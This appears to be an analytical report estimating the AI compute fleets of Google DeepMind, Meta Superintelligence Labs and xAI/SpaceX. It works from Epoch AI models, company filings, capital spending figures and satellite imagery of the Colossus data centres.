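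The comparison seems to support a lower limit. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. If its chips were split the same way, fewer than 600,000 of its estimated 1.19 million H100e were serving customers. Epoch's median of 35% therefore implies that Gemini's business customers had about as much computing power as all of Anthropic's customers, although Google ranked third. Google may have used more chips per dollar of sales, but 600,000 still looks high.

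Google's traffic figures support the same conclusion. In February, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that customers were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through direct access to Google's models. Spread over 600,000 H100e, that is about 280 tokens per second per H100e. The eight-GPU B200 server described earlier is equivalent to roughly 20 H100e and can generate about 3,000 tokens per second of the open model GLM-5 for a single user, or about 150 per H100e. Its total output is much higher when it serves many users at once.

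Gemini may be a much larger model than GLM-5, and Google needs spare chips for busy hours. Google Cloud had also sold more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, its business subscription, and it offers image and video models. These could account for a good part of the 600,000. Still, 35% seems more likely to be too high than too low.

### DeepMind's share of internal computing

The internal half includes DeepMind's research and training, Gemini's consumer products (such as the Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search), and everything else Google does with accelerators. Epoch assumes that DeepMind gets 57% and calls this, along with DeepMind's share of Cloud, perhaps the most uncertain number in the model.

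Part of the evidence is an expense line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities". Alphabet says this is mainly shared AI research and development, though it also covers philanthropy, some legal and staff costs, and certain fines. The total was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, a rate of about $22 billion a year. Epoch infers that Alphabet was spending perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year on AI research and development at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for the year.

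Converting that money into a chip count also requires assuming what share of it paid for computing, rather than salaries and data, and what an hour of computing costs Google. Epoch thinks DeepMind's cost is under $1 per H100e-hour, since TPUs are cheap and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit. At $1 an hour, one H100e costs $8,760 a year. OpenAI spent about 42% of its research budget on compute. If DeepMind spent the same share of a $15 billion to $20 billion budget, it had about 720,000 to 960,000 H100e for research and training. A quarter of the budget would give 430,000 to 570,000, and half would give 860,000 to 1.14 million.

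Epoch treats the expense line as weak evidence for roughly 1 million H100e and doesn't use it directly in the model. A million H100e would be 58% of the internal half, not counting the chips that serve Gemini to consumers. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users by early 2026, so serving them must have taken a significant number of chips as well. If Epoch's reading of the expense line is right, the 57% estimate is too low.

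SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher still, attributing roughly 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind training, which Epoch takes to include research. That would be about 1.37 million H100e. None of it would be in the Cloud half, so DeepMind's training alone would take 80% of the internal half. Only about 340,000 H100e would remain for consumer Gemini, advertising, video recommendations and Google's other internal work. Consumer Gemini could easily use most of that.

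The 40% and the 50/50 split can hardly both be right if they refer to the same measure of the same fleet. They are easier to reconcile if the finance chief's "half" was a share of money. In the extreme case above, where Cloud has only a quarter of the computing power, DeepMind training would take 53% of the internal part and leave about 1.2 million H100e for other uses. If Cloud had 35% or 40%, the amount left would still be workable. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated DeepMind's training, or counted research that Epoch would assign to another part of Google.

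Google's history is a more general reason to expect DeepMind's share to be large. In 2023 Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the existence of the search business, and DeepMind has been the centre of the response. Google owned enough chips to match OpenAI's fleet, and the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue gave it a strong reason to do so. Google could therefore have given DeepMind half its chips and had reason to, but this is not direct evidence that it did.

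Google has many other profitable uses for accelerators. Its advertising business has revenue similar to Meta's, and Meta uses a large part of its fleet to choose the advertisements and posts people see. Google ranks search results, recommends YouTube videos, and runs translation and maps, and Alphabet owns the self-driving car company Waymo. Ashkenazi gave compute for Search, Cloud and Waymo as examples when explaining how Alphabet decides on investments. If these uses needed 1 million H100e, DeepMind would be left with about 42% of the internal half.

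The argument from Search has weakened, though, because Search increasingly runs on Gemini. Epoch counts the chips behind Search's AI answers as DeepMind's, so growth in that part of Search raises DeepMind's share. Advertising is harder to classify. Google has used Gemini to match advertisements to searches, releasing new versions almost every month for two years. Epoch intends to exclude advertising, but outsiders can't tell how many chips do this work or whose budget covers them.

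### How much the two shares change the answer

If Google is running 3.42 million H100e, split evenly between Cloud and internal use, each percentage point added to DeepMind's share of either half gives it about 17,000 more H100e. The table below uses the low, middle and high values from Epoch's ranges.

| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 40% of the internal half | 57% of the internal half | 81% of the internal half |
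|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 million | 1.32 million | 1.73 million |
| 35% | 1.28 million | 1.57 million | 1.98 million |
| 61% | 1.73 million | 2.02 million | 2.43 million |

The highest result is more than twice the lowest, even though the number of chips Google owns is the same throughout. Epoch assumes a 50% correlation between the two shares, which makes the results in the top-left and bottom-right corners of the table more likely and widens the final interval.

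The estimate for DeepMind also depends on the share of Google's chips in operation. DeepMind's 46% would be about 2 million H100e if 88% of the chips were running, and about 1.26 million if 55% were.

Whether DeepMind or OpenAI had the larger fleet depends on where the true values fall in these ranges, and the evidence is too weak to say which was ahead. Epoch AI's estimates suggest OpenAI may have had a narrow lead. DeepMind would match OpenAI's central estimate of 1.74 million H100e if it had 51% of Google's running chips instead of 46%. Raising its share of the chips Google uses internally from 57% to 67% would close the gap, and both the expense line and SemiAnalysis's figure suggest a share at least that high. But if its estimated 35% share of Cloud's chips is too high, the two errors would at least partly cancel out. Cutting that share to 25% would bring DeepMind's total back to about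 1.57 million.

Google's allocation can also change quickly. Ashkenazi called the ability to move TPU capacity to where it is needed "incredibly important". DeepMind could therefore have more chips for a few months during a large training run than it has at the end of the year.

The estimate for the end of 2024 is even less certain. Google didn't say how it divided its compute that year, so Epoch applies a single DeepMind share of 44% (interval 25% to 76%) to about 960,000 running H100e, which gives 420,000 H100e (interval 214,000 to 775,000). Epoch extended the share back from its 2025 model and calls it "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's apparent almost fourfold growth in 2025 therefore comes almost entirely from the growth of Google's whole fleet, and isn't evidence that Google changed its priorities.

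### TPU shipments in 2026, and who receives them

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster. The average was about 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly above the TPUv7's 2.3, which fits with Broadcom starting to ship the next-generation TPU 8i in volume that quarter.

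Most of the increase seems to have come within a few months. Second-quarter shipments of about 1 million H100e were hardly larger than the 976,000 that Epoch counted for the last quarter of 2025, though the comparison is loose because Broadcom's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters.

Forecasts for all of 2026 vary widely. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that production forecasts for the year rose from about 2 million chips to about 4 million. An industry expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million. By Epoch's figures, Broadcom shipped roughly 1.3 million in the second and third quarters together. If the first quarter resembled the second and the fourth matches the third, the total will be about 2.6 million. On the same first-quarter assumption, reaching 4 million would take more than 2 million in the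 fourth quarter.

Google no longer keeps all the TPUs that Broadcom makes. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the company delivered the TPUv7 in high volume to both Anthropic and Google during the quarter, while the first 8i chips were for Google (Constellation Research). SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* also names Meta as a big customer. None of these companies has published how the shipments were divided. Broadcom's shipments also won't include the TPU 8t, another version that the chip designer MediaTek is producing.

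Google's stock can still be estimated roughly. If Broadcom also shipped about 1 million H100e in the first quarter, it shipped about 4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, more than all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. Google would then own TPUs worth about 5.7 million H100e if it kept half of those shipments and 7.7 million if it kept them all, plus its Nvidia GPUs. The true number is probably well below the upper figure because of deliveries to Anthropic, and not all of these chips would have been running by the end of the third quarter.

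*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sales of complete TPU systems to outside customers made a meaningful contribution to Google Cloud's revenue growth in the third quarter. Alphabet's inventory also rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but systems awaiting delivery to customers are a likely cause. The chips in those systems would appear in Google's accounts but never join its fleet.

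### Spending and allocation in late 2026

Capital spending is a better guide to Google's own fleet, because companies normally record goods they intend to sell as inventory, not capital spending. The figures below are Alphabet's, as reported by Rijo.

| Quarter | Capital spending | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $24.0 billion | 83% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $27.9 billion | 95% |
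| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion | 107% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion | 100% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | 114% |

In February, Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026. By July it had raised the plan to $195–205 billion, with about 60% for servers and a further increase expected in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so meeting the plan requires another $63–73 billion in the last quarter.

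At 60%, servers would cost about $120 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. The number of H100e Google adds could grow faster or slower than its server spending. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but Alphabet has warned that component prices and the timing of payments can shift its spending.

Ashkenazi's statement in March that half or slightly more would go to Cloud appears to be the latest public figure for the split. Demand from Cloud's customers has grown quickly since then. Cloud's revenue rose 103% over a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, while revenue from Google's search, advertising and other consumer services rose 11%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Cloud's revenue now includes TPU systems delivered to customers, so it no longer closely tracks Cloud's use of Google's own chips.

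On the July investor call, Google's managers said they allocate computing power to DeepMind's development of frontier models before dividing the rest among Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They also described capacity rented from other companies, including SpaceX, as a temporary way to serve large Cloud customers. Some industry observers nevertheless think that Google's confidence in DeepMind has weakened in 2026. We also can't infer from DeepMind's priority how many chips it gets. If it still had 46% of a running fleet that had doubled since the end of 2025, it would have about 3.1 million H100e, but there is no direct evidence for either the doubling or the unchanged share.

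## Meta: dividing one fleet between AI models and advertising

Meta, like Google, owns most of the chips its AI lab uses, so outsiders have to estimate the lab's share of a larger fleet. Meta's fleet is simpler to divide than Google's because Meta had no cloud business in 2025. Some of Meta's chips serve Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which develops its Muse models and does basic AI research. Many others run recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

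Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI had available in total. Epoch's central estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is 996,000. The main source of uncertainty is how Meta divides its chips, which it doesn't publish.

### Meta's announcements and what became of them

Meta forecast that it would have about 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Epoch now estimates that Meta had bought 829,000 H100e by then, 603,000 from Nvidia and the rest from AMD, and that about 562,000 of the total were running. The forecast looks accurate if Meta was counting only Nvidia chips or only running chips. If it was counting every chip it had bought, it beat the forecast by more than a third.

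The target for 2025 is harder to check because Meta gave it as a number of GPUs. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that Meta would end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 458,000 H100e of AMD chips. If Meta had the same mix of Hoppers and Blackwells as OpenAI, it owned around 1.1 million Nvidia GPUs. The AMD chips would add at most 350,000 GPUs, if they were all MI300Xs. On these assumptions, Meta had bought almost 1.5 million GPUs but was running only about 1.1 million. It probably reached the target if Zuckerberg meant GPUs bought, but may have missed it if he meant GPUs in operation.

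Meta also announced several clusters (groups of GPUs linked closely enough to train one model), including two with 24,000 H100s each. That size is credible because Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. In late 2024, it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said would train frontier models.

There is less evidence that Meta used the largest cluster as a single machine. The biggest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, which is more than either earlier cluster held but a third of the new one. It is also unclear whether Meta merged the earlier clusters into the new one.

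The clusters give a rough minimum for the AI lab's share in 2024. The cluster of 100,000 H100s was 18% of Meta's running fleet, and all three clusters together were 26% if they didn't overlap. Epoch assumes that the recommendation teams didn't share the largest cluster, but it isn't certain. Its central estimate for the lab's share that year is 45%, or 248,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 124,000 to 480,000.

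### From 2.31 million H100e to 996,000

For 2025, Epoch starts with the chips Meta owns, as it does for Google, but uses a single share to estimate how many go to the AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). It then adds the chips Meta rented, all of which it assigns to MSL.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.84 million H100e | 1.42 to 2.37 million |
| AMD chips owned | 458,000 H100e | 344,000 to 614,000 |
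| Total owned | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87 to 2.84 million |
| Share in operation | 74% | 62% to 91% |
| Running fleet | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31 to 2.29 million |
| MSL's share | 52% | 33% to 81% |
| MSL's part of the owned fleet | 892,000 H100e | 531,000 to 1.52 million |
| Rented capacity | 91,000 H100e | 0 to 279,000 |
| MSL's available fleet | 996,000 H100e | 606,000 to 1.64 million |

An error in the AMD estimate would have a limited effect on MSL's total. If Meta had bought no AMD chips in 2025, the total would fall by about 90,000 H100e.

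MSL's share affects the estimate much more. Each percentage point adds about 17,000 H100e, so raising the share from 33% to 81% increases MSL's total from about 660,000 to 1.48 million. To match OpenAI's 1.74 million, MSL would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips. That would have left almost none for the systems that support Meta's advertising, which brings in nearly all its revenue. MSL therefore very probably had fewer chips than OpenAI.

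### How much goes to recommendation systems

In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. Core business spending includes items unrelated to AI, so recommendation systems may not have received more than half of the AI chips.

Epoch gives an example. Suppose 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI, and the core business got 51% of the total. The 30% that didn't go to AI all counts as core business, which leaves 21% for recommendation systems. They would then have received 21 ÷ 70, or 30%, of the AI spending, and generative AI would have received the other 70%. In general:

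recommendation share of AI spending = (core business share − non-AI share) ÷ AI share

The table applies this formula to other values.

| AI's share of capital spending | Core business gets 51% | Core business gets 60% | Core business gets 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 33% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 80% | 39% | 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 51% | 60% | 70% |

Meta gave neither of the two inputs, so its statement is consistent with almost any plausible split. The statement also covered planned spending for one year, while the fleet at the end of 2025 included chips from earlier years.

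Two outside estimates of the split are more direct. In mid-2025, industry analysts said on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems, though Epoch describes this as an offhand remark. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the computing power Meta added in 2025 to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

MSL's share of Meta's fleet depends on what it had before 2025 as well as on its share of that year's additions. By Epoch's estimates, Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e in 2025. If MSL got half of that and kept the 248,000 it had before, it ended the year with 48% of the fleet. SemiAnalysis assigns MSL only a small part of the 2024 total, although the lab didn't exist under that name yet. If that part was 10%, MSL ended 2025 with 37% of the fleet.

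Both results are below Epoch's 52%, and so is the podcast estimate of 40% to 50% for everything except recommendation. But Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI during 2025. It spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Zuckerberg promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta could have moved existing GPUs to the lab as well as giving it new ones. Significant transfers of this kind are likely but undocumented, and they would make Epoch's 52% reasonable. If the share were 45%, MSL would have about 865,000 H100e.

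Meta also had a strong financial reason to keep its recommendation systems well supplied with chips. They support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, and the company credits them with much of its growth in 2025. The systems use large transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs.

The two uses are becoming harder to separate. On its July 2026 investor call, Meta (2026) said that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram, and that it had begun using Muse models to classify and summarise videos. It has also put a generative model into the system that selects advertisements. GPUs doing this work run the lab's technology to improve the core business, and Meta hasn't published whether it counts them under the lab or the core business.

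### What CoreWeave's accounts show about rented chips

Meta began signing large cloud deals in the second half of 2025. Press reports and company announcements covered four of them:

| Supplier | Reported value | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion, to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion over six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion, length not reported | $3.3 billion if over six years |
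| Nebius | $3 billion over five years | $0.6 billion |

$7.8 billion a year would rent about 660,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, Epoch's median price for Meta. Including all of these chips in the 2025 estimate would raise MSL's total by more than half, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they were already running.

CoreWeave's two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to its filing, and no other customer exceeded 10%. The filing doesn't name the top two, but Epoch identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI. The largest had also provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft has long been its dominant customer. OpenAI signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025.

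If Epoch is right, Meta paid CoreWeave less than $200 million in the quarter, or less than $800 million a year. That is about a third of the contract's full annual value and enough to rent at most 68,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour. If Meta was instead the 20% customer, the maximum would double to 136,000 H100e. But OpenAI would then have to account for less than 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the size of its contracts.

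The limit applies to revenue from one supplier, averaged over the three months after the date Epoch's estimate covers. CoreWeave's chief executive had said the capacity would arrive in 2026, so Meta was probably using even less of it in December 2025. Epoch assumes the other deals started similarly slowly. It gives a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of the year, and otherwise puts the spending at $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Even at $3.5 billion a year, Meta would be renting only about 300,000 H100e.

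### Prometheus, Hyperion and the fleet in late 2026

Meta's main training site is Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that the site's first phase was complete and that Meta had used it to train the Muse models, including Muse Wonder. The site has "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, housed in ordinary data centre buildings and structures designed to be built quickly. If it has at least 200,000 GPUs, each as fast as a GB200, Prometheus alone provides more than 500,000 H100e.

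Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about 1 million GPUs. That would be at least 2.5 million H100e, and more once it adds Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Meta calls the site "gigawatt-scale", but a million GB200s would need about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power. A count based on exactly one gigawatt would therefore be less than half of Meta's target.

The other very large site is Hyperion, in Louisiana. Meta raised its investment there from $10 billion to $50 billion in July, and the planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). If all of that were IT power for GB200s, it would support about 6 million H100e. At $37,000 per GPU, the GPUs alone would cost almost $90 billion, so the $50 billion either excludes most of the chips or pays for only part of the site. Outside investors will own part of Hyperion,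 which Epoch AI notes will make it harder to say whose chips they are.

| Site | Announced size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Ohio | About 1 million GPUs | First phase complete; hundreds of thousands of GPUs in October 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | Investment raised in July 2026 |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | Venture with the investment company BlackRock, announced in July 2026 |
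| Alberta, Canada | 1 GW | Announced in July 2026; two to three years to build |

The Alberta details come from Collins (2026), in *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*.

Meta's own sites now account for a minority of its new capacity. In the SemiAnalysis report *Meta Compute*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) found that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from other firms in the first half of 2026. These contracts include both cloud deals, where the supplier owns the chips, and colocation, where Meta rents space in a building for its own chips. The 5 gigawatts therefore shouldn't be counted entirely as owned chips or entirely as rented ones, and much of it won't be running this year.

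Even so, rented chips have probably become a much larger part of MSL's fleet. If the four 2025 deals were now running in full, they would provide about seven times the 91,000 H100e that Epoch estimated for the end of that year. Meta has since signed another contract with CoreWeave.

Capital spending suggests that the owned fleet is growing rapidly too. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's third-quarter spending was nearly double that of a year earlier. In July the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. But when Meta (2026) raised an earlier forecast by $10 billion in its first-quarter results, it mainly cited higher component prices, so some of the increase bought no additional computing power.

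Meta owned about 11.5% of the world's chips at the end of 2025. If it kept that share, it would own about 4.8 million of the 42 million H100e projected earlier to be sold by the end of September 2026. MSL's share of that fleet is as uncertain as before. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe most new capacity goes to MSL, but they also think Meta wants to make its advertising models more than ten times as complex.

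These totals exclude Meta's own MTIA chips, most of which are probably too slow to add much. For example, 500,000 chips, each equal to a tenth of an H100, would add 50,000 H100e, about 2% of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. Meta designed the early versions for recommendation work, so leaving them out probably affects MSL's count even less.

### Chips Meta may rent to others

Zuckerberg told investors in May 2026 that selling computing power was "definitely on the table" if Meta built too much (Axios, *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business*, 2026). Bloomberg then reported that Meta was developing a cloud business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*, the company was considering renting out raw capacity or selling access to models running on its chips.

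On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its compute at well above what it had paid. He expected higher margins from selling AI services than from renting out the chips, and said it would be foolish to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit. Meta was still buying capacity from other companies because, he said, there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand.

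High prices could still persuade Meta to rent out chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that renting out 200 megawatts on terms like those SpaceX obtained would bring in $10 billion a year. If the chips were GB200s and the 200 megawatts refers to IT power, that is about 240,000 H100e at $4.80 an hour each, more than three times what Epoch estimates Meta pays for rented chips.

A deal of that size would remove 240,000 H100e from the fleet available to MSL without changing the number of chips Meta owns. Under SpaceX's terms, either side can cancel at 90 days' notice, so the chips could return to MSL within a few months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also believe that Meta was in final talks to run private copies of Anthropic's Claude on its own hardware. Under Epoch's rule, whether those chips counted towards Anthropic's fleet would depend on who paid for them and who booked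 the revenue.

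## xAI and SpaceX: counting chips in the Colossus data centres

SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, has nearly all its computing power in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which makes its fleet the easiest to count among the large US developers. Until May 2026 xAI had both sites to itself, so estimators didn't have to guess how a parent company divides its chips, as they do for Google and Meta. Musk often announced how many GPUs the sites held. Since May 2026 SpaceX has also given chip counts in its securities filings, where false statements can have legal consequences.

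Epoch AI's 90% interval for xAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is correspondingly narrow, running from 587,000 to 787,000 H100e. The top is about 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for Google DeepMind. The available fleet became harder to estimate in 2026, when SpaceX started renting its chips to other AI companies.

### Chips and megawatts in the prospectus

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the GPU count and "compute power" of several clusters. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

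| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Watts per GPU | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 1,300 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 1,910 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2,000 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | At least 1,820 if exactly 220,000 GPUs | At least 556,000 |

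Nvidia's standard servers draw 1,275 watts per H100, 1,833 per GB200 and 1,944 per GB300. SpaceX's figures for the three completed clusters are only 2% to 4% higher, so they almost certainly cover only the servers. Epoch adds its usual 14% for other computing equipment, which raises the 210 megawatts to 239 megawatts of IT power.

### Dating the clusters from satellite images

SpaceX said it brought the first two clusters at Colossus 2 online in 91 and 64 days but didn't give the dates. Epoch gets the dates mainly from satellite images.

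AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling units outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit and measures features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then estimates the unit's capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

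The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. In September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each.

Cooling alone doesn't prove that a site is running, because the site also needs electricity. Most large data centres have a substation that connects them to the grid, but Cleanview describes Colossus 2 as having no utility power. Its electricity comes from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so Epoch AI watched the turbines and the site's batteries instead of a substation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the following timeline.

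| Date | What Epoch observed | Estimated capacity running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers; turbines in place but not fully connected | None | None |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected; batteries apparently complete | 278,000 H100e | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | New array of cooling fans almost complete | 278,000 H100e | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | That array operating; another about half built | 556,000 H100e | 490 MW |
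| 15 June 2026 | Enough equipment for most or all of the next phase | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW |

Air quality permits can fill some of the gaps. Operators normally need one for diesel generators or gas turbines, and their applications often list the equipment, planned buildings and owner. But plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly lack enough backup power to run at full load. Epoch used regulatory filings for Colossus 1, but relied on satellite and drone images, its own cooling model and company disclosures for Colossus 2.

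The power supply also limits how many chips a site can run. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 has about 500 megawatts available, 300 from the grid and 198 from turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need 476 megawatts, which is within Cleanview's estimate of the supply.

The cooling model is much less precise than a chip count. In Epoch's tests, its results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, though Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

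Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model instead of publishing it.

Even a rough method can reveal a large exaggeration. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, Epoch published a satellite image that indicated only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In SpaceX's later prospectus, the site's first two clusters total 430 megawatts, which supports Epoch's finding.

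### The count at the end of 2025

By then Colossus 1 was complete, with 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 was running:

Colossus 1: 200,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100e

Colossus 2: 110,000 × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100e

Epoch treats the subtotal of 554,000 H100e as certain. It then adds a median estimate of 61,000 H100e (90% interval: 30,000 to 122,000) for rented chips and small sites, for a total of 615,000.

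The main uncertainty is whether any of the 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 were running by 31 December. The January image suggests they weren't, but Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that some were. That possibility raises the median to 635,000 H100-equivalents and accounts for most of the interval's upper tail. If all 110,000 had been running, the total would have been about 890,000 H100-equivalents.

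Epoch has published two estimates for this date. Its announcement of 9 September 2026 gave a median of 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000, while its documentation gives a median of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The medians differ by only 3%. The documentation's figures are preferable because Epoch describes them as coming from the current published model run. The announcement's figures must come from a different version, because their lower bound is below the 554,000 that the current model uses as its minimum for Colossus alone. Epoch's changelog doesn't explain the change, since it lists only the initial release on 3 September.

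Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval of 171,000 to 237,000. At Colossus 1, Epoch dates the first 100,000 GPUs to 2 September 2024 and the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025. If the second batch was installed at a steady rate between those dates, about 70% of it would have been operating by the end of December. Epoch uses a median of 67% for that share and adds 34,000 H100e for rented chips and small sites.

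### How much xAI could have been renting

xAI rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 in 2024, and probably kept them. No other rental contract of that period is public, so Epoch uses SpaceX's accounts to estimate how large the rented fleet could have been.

In 2025, spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" in SpaceX's AI business rose by $1,440 million for research and by $412 million for serving customers, or about $1.85 billion in total. Much of this probably wasn't rent, because "infrastructure" presumably includes depreciation of the buildings, networks and other equipment around SpaceX's GPUs. SpaceX reported depreciation of the GPUs themselves separately, and that rose by $1,673 million.

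The $1.85 billion is only an increase, so Epoch also needs a figure for 2024. SpaceX spent $1.176 billion on AI research and development that year, including salaries, data and the depreciation of Colossus 1, so rent for research must have been lower. At $2 an hour, the 20,000 H100s from Oracle would have cost $350 million a year. Epoch concludes that xAI was spending between $300 million and $1 billion a year on rented computing at the end of 2024.

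Adding the increase gives an upper limit of roughly $3 billion for 2025, but $1 billion to $2 billion is more plausible. The table converts these amounts at $2 per H100e-hour.

| Rent per year | H100e | Total fleet with Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 611,000 |
| $2 billion | 114,000 | 668,000 |
| $3 billion | 171,000 | 725,000 |

Even at the ceiling, the total is well inside Epoch's interval. The same money would buy more chips at a lower price, but the accounts rule out a large hidden fleet at any price close to $2.

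The rented part also seems to have grown more slowly than the owned part since then. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's research spending on cloud computing and data centre infrastructure rose by $301 million from a year earlier, while GPU depreciation rose by $908 million. If the whole $301 million was rent, it would have paid for about 70,000 more H100e at $2 an hour each.

### From 0.55 million to 1.4 million H100e in six months

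Epoch's timeline puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e in mid-June 2026. Including Colossus 1, SpaceX had about 1.39 million H100e, two and a half times its total at the end of 2025.

That figure is less certain than the one for December. SpaceX wrote on 1 June that the next phase would have at least 220,000 GB300s "once fully operational", but gave no date. Epoch concludes that the whole phase was running two weeks later, because the site appeared to have enough equipment. However, Epoch calculates that the site had enough cooling for only about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough electricity for about 900, but the chips would need 946. If 850 is right, the site could run about 1 million H100e at full load.

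SpaceX, however, put the power of all its installed GPUs at 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March, excluding cooling, while Epoch's estimates for the two sites in early April add up to 830 megawatts. The 170-megawatt difference would be about 75,000 GB300s, or 190,000 H100e. If those chips were running, Epoch's April count is too low. But SpaceX counts GPUs once it has installed them, so its total may include some from the next phase that it hadn't yet switched on.

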